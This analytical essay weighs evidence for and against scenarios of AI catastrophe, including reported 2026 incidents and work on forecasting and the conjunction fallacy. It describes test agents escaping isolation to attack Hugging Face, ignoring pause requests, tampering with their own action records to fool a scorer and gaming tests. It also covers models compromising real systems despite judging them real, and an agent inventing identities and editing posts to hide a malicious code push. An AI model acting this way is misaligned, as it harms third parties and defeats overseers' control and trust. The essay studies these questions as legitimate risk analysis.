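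The experiment is still only weak evidence for the worried view over the relaxed one. The model had learned from millions of human stories, and the scenario included an adulterous executive, a deadline and a compromising email. On either view, you would expect blackmail fairly often, so the likelihood ratio isn't far above 1.

Tests with less contrived scenarios have sometimes found no misbehavior. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four leading models would sabotage research and confirmed no instances. However, Summerfield and colleagues accept the finding that OpenAI's o3 model tried to rewrite the board in 74% of its games against a strong chess program.

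### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, some AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its models could hack. Each agent had to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a secret string, called a flag, to prove it had succeeded.

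OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part in this on 21 July, saying that the models were "hyperfocused" on solving the test and had gone to Hugging Face for the solutions. That motive would make this ordinary cheating, though on an unusual scale. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) suggests a stranger one. Two employees of METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, wrote the report with a colleague from Redwood Research after six days at OpenAI.

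The investigators found that the agents could already work out the correct flags by cheating. But some agents had read the published description of ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had found the flags. So they looked for a way to fool the scorer, and about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face, mainly for clues about how it worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how agents found the flags, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that the attack did not improve their scores.

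Around 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found an improvised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had tasks that turned out to be impossible. No OpenAI model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks before the incident, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

The damage was serious for a company but far from a catastrophe. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took complete control of at least one machine, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported access to some internal datasets and credentials but no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets. Fortune (2026) reported that Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's technical analysis, thought the agent "wasn't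 trying to break things".

The episode is most relevant to the old objection that a system clever enough to be dangerous would know what its makers meant and therefore do it. Many of these agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and probably unauthorised, but joined it anyway because it might help them or the other agents. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly took part. One agent held back, reasoning that it shouldn't harm real infrastructure, until another posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline.

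Summerfield and colleagues would urge caution here, since researchers dispute whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reaches a decision. But these systems did things they described as out of bounds, which the objection predicts such systems won't do. Their behavior is very strong evidence against the view that this was nearly impossible.

The evidence about concealment is more mixed. At least 20% of the agents in METR's sample showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% succeeded, in what seem to have been small trials. In every case the investigators saw, the agents wrote that they wanted to fool the automated scorer. They did not try to hide their reasoning, where people could read about the tampering. They were more like a pupil who forges his working to satisfy an examiner than like the cancer system, which has to deceive the people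 who could stop it.

The agents planned over days rather than years, and often badly. Some gave up their own chances of passing to run experiments for the group. Others blocked one another's work and ignored requests to pause.

Training was part of the cause. OpenAI found that attempts to search for hidden files and evaluation code had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that the training had then reinforced them. Reward hacking had grown into a general habit, as people who hold the worried view would expect.

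People also missed early signs. An internal team at OpenAI had seen an agent using a message board in late May, but the managers who handled a related security problem in early July didn't understand the significance of that finding. Hugging Face did detect the intrusion and shut it down within days, and that part of the incident supports the relaxed view.

METR's investigators acknowledge several limits to their findings. They had to delegate much of the reading to unreliable AI agents, they couldn't question the main model, and OpenAI set the scope and could redact non-public information. They also didn't investigate whether the agents under study would have done something worse in other circumstances, so the fact that those agents were only trying to pass a test gives little reassurance about what they would have been willing to do to pass it.

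OpenAI measured how much the test conditions mattered and found that the tendency to compromise infrastructure "can drop over 100x" with the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT users get, according to CyberScoop. This is a reason not to apply rates from such tests to everyday use. But everyday use is so large that even a low rate could produce many cases. For example, if the rate fell from 1 task in 100 to 1 in 10,000, a million tasks a day would still produce 100 cases.

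### Six runs out of 141,006

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, which found that a Claude model had broken into real systems in six of them. The break-ins affected three organisations, and the two that Anthropic had managed to reach hadn't noticed them.

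Claude attacked real targets in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. All six involved hacking exercises that were supposed to take place inside a simulation. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. The figures don't show how often Claude attacks real targets when it gets the chance, because nobody has said how many of the other runs offered the chance.

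Claude Opus 4.7 accounted for four of the six. It couldn't reach its fictional target, found a real company with the same name, and gained access to a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In each run it eventually wrote that the system was real but continued anyway. In another case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. It had written that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but then returned to the conclusion that everything around it was simulated, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. The third model, which Anthropic uses only for research, compromised a company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

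Anthropic found "no evidence" of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The company has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the facts it published mostly support it. Finding no such goal is less reassuring than it sounds, because the system in the cancer-drug scenario has no goal of its own either.

The research model's decision to stop is some evidence for the relaxed view. That view would be more plausible if newer models reliably stopped when they learned that a target was real. But this was one run of one model, in a different exercise from the others, and Anthropic says it would need more tests to be confident.

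### Nineteen actions in 122 runs

The clearest case of AI systems deceiving people comes from AISI, whose researchers had been so sceptical a year earlier. In late July 2026, AISI was running a hacking exercise with real internet access and the developers' filters switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs across seven models. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions affecting real people or organisations.

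| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the worst sequence, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to pressure the volunteer who had to approve the code. When somebody challenged it publicly, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The volunteer refused the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but warned that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on somebody being alert.

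The agent was trying to solve the exercise, and AISI had neither told it to deceive anyone nor told it not to. In some runs a faulty prompt made the task seem impossible within the rules, which probably encouraged the behaviour. But other agents broke the rules even though they had everything they needed to solve the task properly, so the faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation.

The 21% figure is less reliable than it looks. Most of the 19 actions were part of one long effort by one agent, which left public messages and accounts that later agents found and reused. The runs therefore weren't independent, and another 43 runs might give a very different figure. AISI also can't tell whether or when the agent took its targets to be real.

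Even so, this work addresses some of the criticisms in *Lessons from a Chimp*. AISI reported the number of runs and the results for each group, and nobody had written a story to tempt the agent into deceit. Someone who holds the relaxed view would have had less reason to expect deception here than in a contrived office drama, so the likelihood ratio should be higher than for the blackmail.

The three incidents overlap as evidence, so multiplying their likelihood ratios would overstate their combined weight. All three came from hacking tests with safeguards reduced or removed, in which the agents had orders to break into something, and Mythos 5 appears in two of them. Once you know about one incident, the others are less surprising on either view. If each had a likelihood ratio of 3, multiplying them would give 27, enough to take someone from 10% to 75%, but the combined ratio is probably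 much closer to 3.

### The drug scenario against the evidence

The table below compares the eight steps of the cancer-drug scenario with observed AI behaviour. "Only in tests" covers both stories that researchers wrote to provoke bad behaviour, like the blackmail, and hacking exercises that went wrong by accident, which are stronger evidence.

| Step | Status | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A company sets a measurable target | Observed in use | Hospital software that predicted cost instead of need |
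| 2. The system pursues the target rather than what people meant | Observed in use for simple software; only in tests for agents that described their actions as out of bounds | The same software; the Hugging Face attack, as METR describes it |
| 3. It plans over years and for a whole population | Never observed | Agents that worked together for about five days |
| 4. It foresees objections and conceals its plan | Only in tests | The fake identities and edited posts that AISI found |
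| 5. It designs a compound that passes trials and kills later | Never observed | None |
| 6. Every safeguard misses the danger | Observed in use for accidental harm from drugs; never for a deliberate plan of this kind | Drugs that regulators withdrew years after approval |
| 7. Nearly everyone takes the drug | Never observed | Covid-19 vaccines, which reached roughly 70% of people |
| 8. The survivors cannot recover | Never observed | Only the simulated trees of Shah and colleagues |

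The evidence has changed most for step 4. When Wiblin told the drug story in 2017, a system that hid its actions from people was speculation. By August 2026 there was a documented attempt, which lasted days and failed because one volunteer read some code carefully. That attempt makes the scenario's assumption about motive and method easier to accept, but it doesn't support the assumption that such a plan would succeed against drug regulators for a decade.

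The steps that nobody has observed are mostly the ones that turn a harmful product into an existential catastrophe. Judged by the likelihood ratio, their absence gives little support to the relaxed view. The worried view is about systems far more capable than today's, so neither view implies that anyone should have seen a decade-long plot or an undetectable poison by now. Step 8 is an extreme case, because nobody would be alive to record it if it had ended in extinction.

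## Can the scenarios be tested before a catastrophe?

A scenario can be tested before the catastrophe if it makes *intermediate predictions* about what we should observe by then if the scenario is right. If it ends in extinction, nobody will be left to confirm the last step. Some critics think the people most worried about AI have avoided making intermediate predictions.

### The charge of unfalsifiability

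Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu's *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) makes this charge against Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book that contains the Sable story. The three co-founded Mechanize, a company whose critics say its work will destroy the world, so they have a stake in the answer.

Yudkowsky and Soares have a theory about what today's training methods do to a system's motives. Barnett and his co-authors want that theory to predict something about the systems that come before superintelligence. They agree it would be unreasonable to ask for an existing hostile superintelligence as evidence, but if the theory can't predict anything about earlier systems, they call it "functionally unfalsifiable". Similarly, a volcanologist who expects an eruption can usually name some earlier signs, such as small earthquakes. If she said there would be no signs, she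 would need to explain how she knew the eruption was coming.

Barnett and colleagues also criticize how Yudkowsky and Soares, who were writing about AI long before language models, responded to new evidence. They say the two didn't foresee that such capable models would be so easy to make friendly, but have since maintained that their theory was compatible with this all along.

Friendly chatbots don't reassure Yudkowsky and Soares, who argue that developers trained the models until they sounded friendly, so the friendliness is poor evidence of what is going on inside. Many different goals could lead a system to act friendly, and most of them would turn out badly if a powerful system pursued them hard. Barnett and colleagues reply that you could say this about anybody. A colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office may be generous, or she may be planning to poison everyone. You could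 even argue that most possible goals that involve sharing cookies aren't generous. But the poisoning theory is implausible unless you have a particular reason to suspect her.

The cookie example works partly because we already know a lot about colleagues. People have had countless chances to poison food they brought to work, and almost nobody has. We have no such record for AI systems that could get away with taking over. A colleague's cookies would also be weaker evidence of kindness if her employer had spent years training her to bring them. Still, the example shows that a long list of possible bad motives isn't a reason to expect one.

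### Human or alien misbehaviour

Yudkowsky and Soares offer some evidence in an online appendix that lists six kinds of misbehaviour. These include the blackmail by Claude Opus 4, regular cheating on coding tasks by another Claude model, ChatGPT flattering its users after an update, and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Yudkowsky and Soares think this is what you'd expect if AI systems have alien drives, and not what you'd expect if it were easy to make them nice.

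Barnett and colleagues point out that everything on the list is recognisably human. People blackmail, cheat and flatter, and Hitler was a person. Because the behaviour is also rare, they think a theory of "human drives" fits the evidence better.

Neither side said beforehand what would count as alien, and people have done so many terrible things that nearly any harmful act resembles one of them. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, could be called human because pupils also cheat in exams, or alien because few pupils would break into a company to satisfy an examiner who wasn't checking. Since both theories can fit the attack, it doesn't support one over the other.

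Human motives wouldn't make a powerful system safe. One reader of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that a single superintelligent human would also be very dangerous, because they would have preferences other people don't share. This reply supports the general worry about AI but not Yudkowsky and Soares's own argument, which relies heavily on the motives being strange.

### Does good behaviour count for nothing?

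Defenders of these scenarios answer the demand for earlier signs by arguing that some failures should appear only once a system is capable enough to succeed, because a system that wanted to take over would gain nothing by trying and failing. Wiblin made much the same argument about the off switch.

That is a coherent prediction, but people who count misbehaviour as evidence for it must also count the absence of misbehaviour as evidence against it. In the earlier example, an observation with a 60% chance on the worried view and a 20% chance on the relaxed one raised a 10% belief in the worried view to 25%. The chances of looking for it and not finding it are 40% and 80%, so the likelihood ratio is 1/2 and the 10% falls to about 5%.

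Yudkowsky and Soares treat current misbehaviour as evidence, so to be consistent they must also give current good behaviour some weight, though they can give most of it very little. A chatbot would almost certainly answer politely whether or not they are right, because developers trained it to be polite. An honest report from an agent that could have cheated unnoticed should count for more.

Someone could avoid this by claiming that dangerous systems will behave perfectly until they can win. Good behaviour then wouldn't be evidence against the theory, but the blackmail wouldn't be evidence for it either. The break-ins of 2026 would be slight evidence against it, since a system waiting for its chance wouldn't draw attention to itself for the sake of a test score.

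A patient system also has to judge correctly when it's strong enough. Suppose 20 successive models all secretly want to take over, and each has a 10% chance of overestimating itself and trying too early. The chance that none tries too early is 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 12%. A long run of models without a failed attempt would therefore be decent evidence that they weren't all hostile. However, the 10% figure is invented, and the models might share the same good judgement, in which case observing 20 would provide little more evidence than observing one.

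### Only one chance

Yudkowsky and Soares think the central difficulty is a gap between "before" and "after". Before the gap, an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to stop people changing its goals. After it, the AI would succeed if it tried. Engineers can test their ideas only before the gap, but those ideas have to work on the first try after it.

Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect such a sharp line. They say that Microsoft would be hard to shut down but can't easily take over the world, and that AI systems will pass through a similar middle stage in which people can notice and fix problems. They argue that this already works, and that OpenAI's models became much easier to control between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because the company released them, saw what went wrong and corrected it.

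Yudkowsky and Soares answered a related objection, about gradual AI development, by comparing AI to dragons that people are trying to enslave. They argue that it hardly matters how slowly the dragons grow, because once mature they will act together to kill people. Barnett and colleagues object that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether raising them slowly would help. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to other sceptics by a group of forecasters at the AI Futures Project, gives a better answer, which is that gradual change can still be very fast. It uses the example of Mount Everest, which has no sudden jumps when measured millimetre by millimetre but is still dangerously steep to ski down.

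Having only one chance limits how many mistakes people can survive, but they can still learn beforehand. Engineers who get one chance to land a probe on Mars still test its parachute on Earth. Someone who thinks the parachute will tear should be able to name a test on Earth that it would fail. Tests on AI systems that couldn't win a conflict with people can't exactly copy the conditions for a system that could, so even an excellent record would leave some doubt. How much doubt depends on how long the middle stage lasts and whether people use it for testing.

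### Arguments without data

Another reader of the essay objected that it is "silly" to cite a lack of empirical evidence when somebody argues that a future technology logically implies certain risks. The reader could already think of a way for a system to deceive the people training it, and considered that enough reason to worry that a superhuman system might do the same.

An argument that AI could cause a catastrophe can be valid before one happens, but its premises still need evidence. An engineer can calculate that a bridge will collapse under 100 tonnes without loading it, but only because someone has measured the strength of the steel by breaking samples. Similarly, the arguments about AI depend on premises about what training produces. Imagining a deceptive strategy shows only that such a strategy is possible, but researchers can test those premises on present systems.

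The AI Futures Project gives an example of people putting too much weight on a lack of data. In early March 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen described two camps that disagreed about the new coronavirus. One camp extrapolated from its rapid spread in Wuhan and expected a pandemic. The other noted that this forecast relied on unproven assumptions, such as that the virus would spread in other countries as it had in Wuhan. The first camp was right, and waiting for proof would have wasted time.

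It's a good warning, but the first camp had already seen the virus spreading fast and only lacked data about what would happen next. Some worries about AI are similar, because researchers have already seen systems cheat and deceive. The cancer-drug scenario is much less similar, because nobody has observed a system that plans over decades or a poison that passes every trial.

The reader also complained that sceptics dismiss experiments that demonstrate bad behaviour as artificial. The sceptics are sometimes right, as with the blackmail figures. But a sceptic who would dismiss any possible experiment holds an unfalsifiable position too.

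### Failing at small jobs first

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that we can expect warnings because organisations don't trust a system with important decisions until it has done well at less important ones. For example, a robot asked to get paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible might take this literally and ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips. Its owners would then shut it down and redesign it, so it would never get control of the world's resources.

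On whether the scenarios can be tested before a catastrophe, the AI Futures Project gives the example of Grok. Somebody had instructed the chatbot to avoid political correctness, and it followed the instruction so literally that it called itself MechaHitler on one of the world's most influential websites. The company had apparently not checked for this behavior. It took Grok down briefly, then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it factual questions.

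The project argues more broadly that the least careful users determine how quickly AI is adopted. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on cases such as criminal risk prediction, where institutions still mostly use decades-old statistical methods. The project replies that individuals don't wait for institutions, and cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions.

Grok's outburst partly fits both accounts. It was an early, visible failure in a chatbot, where Narayanan and Kapoor would expect an over-literal system to fail. But they also expect such a failure to limit the system's use, and it barely did. The hospital evidence against their view is stronger. The software that predicted cost instead of need was already in wide use when researchers found the error. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves mention a sepsis detection tool that did well in its developer's tests but missed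 two-thirds of cases in hospitals. During testing, its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for the sepsis it was supposed to predict.

In the cancer-drug scenario, the company gives its system more freedom gradually, so the system would have many small tasks to fail at first. An over-literal system asked to stop tumours growing in mice might suggest a compound that kills the mice, and if asked to reduce reports of nausea, it might sedate the patients. The chemists would soon notice, and no sensible company would then let it plan for the whole population. This is a good reason to doubt that a system that merely takes instructions literally would get far enough to cause a catastrophe.

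Wiblin's system is harder to catch because it can predict what people would object to. It could give the chemists a harmless mouse drug and hold back the poison until later. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem. They expect AI to help people detect it, and they note that developers can examine a system from the inside and don't have to rely on any single defence.

A system that can fool every regulator probably had predecessors that were worse at it, and people should have caught some of them. A company that finds out why a system cheated may be able to remove the cause, but one that only penalises the cheating it detects may end up with a system that cheats when it won't be caught.

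The reply about careless users is weaker for medicines than for software, because a reckless company can put an untested chatbot online but usually can't sell a new drug without trials. Doctors can ask a chatbot for advice without a regulator approving each answer, but doing so wouldn't put the same compound into nearly everybody's body.

### What a testable scenario looks like

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, is a dated scenario of how AI might develop from 2025 onwards. It has two endings and gives figures for things such as test scores and company revenues. Kokotajlo and colleagues say their goal is predictive accuracy, and they tried to be concrete even though this meant describing only one of many possible futures. They later added a note explaining that when they published, they thought 2027 was the single most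 likely year for human-level AI, but their median dates were somewhat later.

Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, said on the AXRP podcast (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that vague statements are more likely to be true, but a detailed one gives people a specific hypothesis to examine. People can also score a detailed statement against what later happens.

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) assesses the project's own scenario. For each measurable prediction, it compares the actual pace of progress with the predicted pace. Overall, progress was roughly 65% as fast as predicted.

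| Prediction for 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| The best score on a coding test, SWE-bench Verified, rises from 72% to 85% by the middle of the year | It reached 74.5% |
| The leading AI company earns $18 billion a year | OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
| A company is worth $500 billion by June | OpenAI reached this value by October |
| The leading company is 3–9 months ahead of its rivals | The lead was 0–2 months |
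| AI agents appear but struggle to gain widespread use | The project judged this correct |

The overall figure depends on how you combine the results. A simple average of the individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The project instead averaged across categories, which gives a lower figure, because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power and would otherwise have dominated the result. People tend to grade their own work generously, but the project chose the lower figure and published its spreadsheet.

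If the scenario is wrong, people can also measure its error and use it to revise the forecast. At 65% of the predicted pace, its rapid climb from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029 instead of within 2027. The project moved this range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 after allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff. Nobody can revise the cancer-drug scenario this way, because it gives no dates or quantities to check.

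Later assessments disagree about the pace of AI progress. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter real research tasks than the scenario projected, and that the gap is growing. But Todd (2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, and finds that most people expected slower progress than occurred.

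The pace of AI progress doesn't test the scenarios' claims about AI motives. Someone could correctly predict when an AI will be able to cause a catastrophe without knowing whether it would. A LessWrong reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* similarly argued that, unlike a benchmark score, the claim that "the model was aligned" can't be graded until something goes badly wrong.

The scenario included a few predictions about behaviour. It predicted that models would flatter researchers and, in rigged demonstrations, hide evidence that they had failed at a task. It also predicted no incidents in ordinary use as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as when Google's Gemini told a user to die. This last prediction was the exercise's clearest test of behaviour, but it has no agreed result. The project admits that Grok's MechaHitler episode may be a counterexample, but isn't sure because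 a footnote had excluded behaviour that users provoked, and users had provoked some of Grok's.

### What would change people's minds

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 sceptics and 11 worried experts to look for better tests. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project. Nine of the sceptics were *superforecasters*, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. For eight weeks, the participants read background material, argued and looked for *cruxes*, the questions whose answers would change their minds most. They preferred questions that would be settled by 2030.

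By the end of the debate, the median sceptic put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12%, and the median worried expert at 20%. The debate had barely changed their estimates, although each side could summarise the other's arguments well. The two groups mostly agreed about future AI capability. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100, and the median worried expert 88%.

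One of the best cruxes between the sceptics and the worried experts was whether METR, or a similar group, would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but would take a real demonstration seriously. The worried experts would relax somewhat if years of progress went by without one. On other questions, the two sides wanted different evidence. The worried experts cared most about whether research on controlling AI's goals succeeds, while the sceptics cared about lethal technologies and about AI systems harmfully seeking power.

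Rosenberg and colleagues expected one of the top cruxes to close about 5% of the gap between the two sides. That figure is an average over all the possible answers, so an unlikely answer could still change someone's estimate a lot. Suppose a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.12% thinks some alarming event has a 1% chance of happening by 2030, and that it would raise her estimate to 5%. If it doesn't happen, her estimate falls to about 0.07%. On average, her estimate moves by only 0.1 percentage points, but the event would multiply it by about 40. An ordinary, expected event would seldom bring together people who disagree this much, since they would already have taken it into account.

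The participants gave these answers in 2023, three years before the attack on Hugging Face. The attack is closer to the demonstration the sceptics asked for than anything they could have seen then, though it ended within days and the agents were trying to pass a test.

### Predictions on which the two sides differ

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which the two teams wrote together for Asterisk, describes their main difference. The *AI 2027* team expects AI to transform the world radically within a decade, while the *AI as Normal Technology* team expects gradual growth like that from earlier technologies. Most of the predictions from this dispute are about speed and ability. For example, according to a comment on *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, Narayanan would significantly change his view if a fairly general personal assistant worked straight out of the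 box in 2025 or 2026.

Sceptics' predictions can be vague as well. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025), written to put its author's expectations on record, predicts that "nothing particularly scary happens" by the end of 2027. Anyone who finds the Hugging Face attack scary will think this prediction has already failed, but the author could reasonably disagree.

The table lists some questions whose answers could help decide between the two sides. Narayanan and Kapoor published the prediction about forecasting and persuasion. The three questions about motives come from the arguments above and would still need dates and numbers before anyone could grade them.

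| Question | Worried answer | Sceptical answer | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can AI clearly beat trained people at forecasting politics, or at persuading others to act against their own interests? | Probably, since human ability is no natural limit | No | Capability |
| When will AI make high-stakes decisions? | As soon as the least careful users allow it | Slowly, after it succeeds in less important uses | Adoption |
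| Do a system's motives follow from its training? | Only loosely, with surprises in new situations | Closely, much as children adopt the morals they grow up with | Motives |
| What happens after developers correct a bad behaviour? | It often continues where nobody checks | It becomes rarer everywhere | Motives |
| As models improve, do people catch more of their deception or less? | Less | More | Motives |

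Researchers could test part of the cancer-drug scenario in the same way. They could ask a drug-design agent for a compound that lowers a marker of cancer in mice, and include data showing that the best-scoring compound damages the liver. They would tell the agent in half of the runs that an independent laboratory will repeat the tests, and in the other half that nobody will. If the agent left the liver damage out of its report more often when it expected no check, that would support the story's claim about concealment. If it reported the damage equally often in both groups, and was equally consistent in other tasks that its developers hadn't trained it for, the claim would be less plausible for such systems. The researchers would also have to look for signs that the agent had recognised the exercise as a test, because this made a large difference in the blackmail experiment.

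## Long chains of steps and the effect of detail

Even if that experiment supported the claim about concealment, the cancer-drug scenario also requires seven other steps. All eight happening together can be much less probable than any one of them. Yet people often find a detailed story more convincing than the bare claim that AI might kill everyone.

### The conjunction rule

The chance that two things both happen can't be higher than the chance that one of them happens:

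*P*(*A* and *B*) ≤ *P*(*B*)

Adding a detail to a story can lower its probability or leave it unchanged, but can't raise it. This follows from the conjunction rule: two things are never more likely to be true together than one of them is alone, whether or not they are related. If one day in five is windy, for example, at most one day in five is both wet and windy, because every wet and windy day is also a windy day.

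The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested more than 3,000 people on dozens of problems and found that they often broke this rule. The best-known problem describes Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and who cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student. Tversky and Kahneman asked 142 students whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second answer can't be more probable, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85% chose it. The description makes Linda sound like a feminist, so the longer statement fits her better.

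Tversky and Kahneman tested whether students had taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. They changed the shorter statement to say that Linda is a bank teller "whether or not" she is active in the feminist movement, and 57% of a new group still rated the longer statement as more likely. When other students chose which statement they would bet on to win $10, 56% chose the longer one. Graduate students who had taken several statistics courses did better, but 36% of them still made the mistake.

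Medical expertise didn't prevent this mistake either. Practising doctors ranked how likely a woman with a blood clot in her lung was to have various symptoms. Shortness of breath is typical of this condition and partial paralysis is very unusual, but most of the doctors thought she was more likely to have both than to have partial paralysis. Over five such problems, an average of 91% made the mistake.

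A motive can also make an event seem more likely. In another problem, the police are investigating Mr P., a businessman with a conviction for smuggling. One group of students considered the possibility that he had killed an employee, and 23% thought this was more likely than his being a drug addict. Another group considered the possibility that he had killed an employee "to prevent him from talking to the police", and 50% thought this was more likely than drug addiction. The second version is narrower, since it excludes killings for revenge or in self-defence. The AI in the cancer-drug scenario also has a motive, since dead people can't get cancer. This makes the killing easier to believe, but it also excludes every other reason an AI might have for killing people.

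### The forecasters and Poland

In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting conference in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance that Russia would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. (Both figures are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high answers.)

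Each forecaster saw only one version, so no individual broke the conjunction rule, but the two averages can't both be right. According to Tversky and Kahneman, people find it easier to judge how likely an effect would be after its cause than how likely the cause and effect are together. The first probability is higher, and it pulls up their estimate of the second. If an invasion has a 0.5% chance of happening and would lead to a suspension half the time, the chance of both is 0.25%, but the number that comes to mind is 50%.

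Another experiment supports this explanation. Asked about a man from a health survey, 58% of students thought he was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than simply to have had a heart attack. When the heart attack and the age belonged to two unrelated men, only 29% made the equivalent mistake.

Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to produce errors, so these percentages don't show how often people make such mistakes in everyday life. They also found that people made fewer errors when asked about a number of people instead of a percentage. When they asked what percentage of men had had heart attacks, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% of students gave a higher figure for the narrower group. When they asked the same questions about 100 men, only 25% did. Someone thinking about AI could similarly imagine 100 possible futures and count those in which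 AI kills most people, which would include every future in which it does so with a poisoned cancer drug.

### Treating each detail as a burden

The forecasters didn't know that anyone would compare their answers. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Burdensome Details*, suggests that to avoid the error, they should have noticed the word "and" and cut their estimates by a factor of at least four. He wants people to consider every detail separately and ask, "How do we know this detail?" For example, if a futurist describes a war that begins when China breaks an arms-control agreement, Yudkowsky asks how the futurist knows that it will be China.

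Evidence for one part of a story also doesn't support the rest. *Burdensome Details* illustrates this with the theory that universes replicate through black holes made by advanced civilisations. Evidence that universes replicate wouldn't show that civilisations were involved. Similarly, the hospital software that predicted cost instead of need is evidence for the first step of the cancer-drug scenario, but not for a molecular clock.

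Two of Yudkowsky's readers defended detailed scenarios. Nick Tarleton pointed out that the forecasters who read about Poland may not have thought of an invasion before, and then realised that one was fairly likely. That would have been a good reason to give a higher estimate than the other group, and their mistake would have been a failure of imagination rather than logic. Another reader, Richard, argued that people who tell a detailed story about the future usually mean that something like it will happen, not that every detail will come true.

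Both replies are reasonable, but neither makes the detailed story more probable than the general event. A forecaster who learns from the Polish example should also raise the estimate for a suspension of relations from any cause. Someone who had never considered that an AI might hide a danger could reasonably become more worried about AI after reading the drug story, but would still be wrong to think that story more likely than an AI disaster of any kind.

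### Multiplying the eight steps

Suppose each of the eight steps has a 0.7 chance of happening, regardless of whether the others happen. The chance that all eight happen is 0.7<sup>8</sup>, or about 0.06. These values are invented, and 0.7 is very generous for some steps. If the chance of making a poison that passes every trial and kills years later were 0.01, the chance of the whole story would be about 0.0008, even with the other seven steps at 0.7.

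But the cancer drug is only one pathway. Suppose there are five independent pathways, each with a chance of 0.7<sup>8</sup>, or about 0.06. The chance that none happens is (1 − 0.7<sup>8</sup>)<sup>5</sup>, or about 0.74, so the chance that at least one happens is about 0.26. Each story could therefore be improbable even if the overall danger were considerable.

Both calculations depend heavily on the steps being independent. Suppose instead that a coin flip decides whether advanced AI is hard to control. If it is, each step has a 0.9 chance, and if it isn't, each has a 0.5 chance. Each step's overall chance is still 0.7, but the correlation between steps raises the chance of all eight to roughly 0.22, the average of 0.9<sup>8</sup> (about 0.43) and 0.5<sup>8</sup> (about 0.004). That is almost four times the chance if the steps were independent.

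Correlation between pathways, by contrast, lowers the chance that at least one occurs. If all five pathways tend to occur in the same futures, the extra pathways add less to that chance.

| Assumption | Chance of one pathway | Chance of at least one of five |
|---|---|---|
| All steps and pathways are independent | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| Each pathway has its own coin flip, which affects all its steps | 0.22 | 0.71 |
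| One coin flip affects every step of every pathway | 0.22 | 0.48 |
| Steps are independent, but the five pathways all happen or all fail together | 0.06 | 0.06 |

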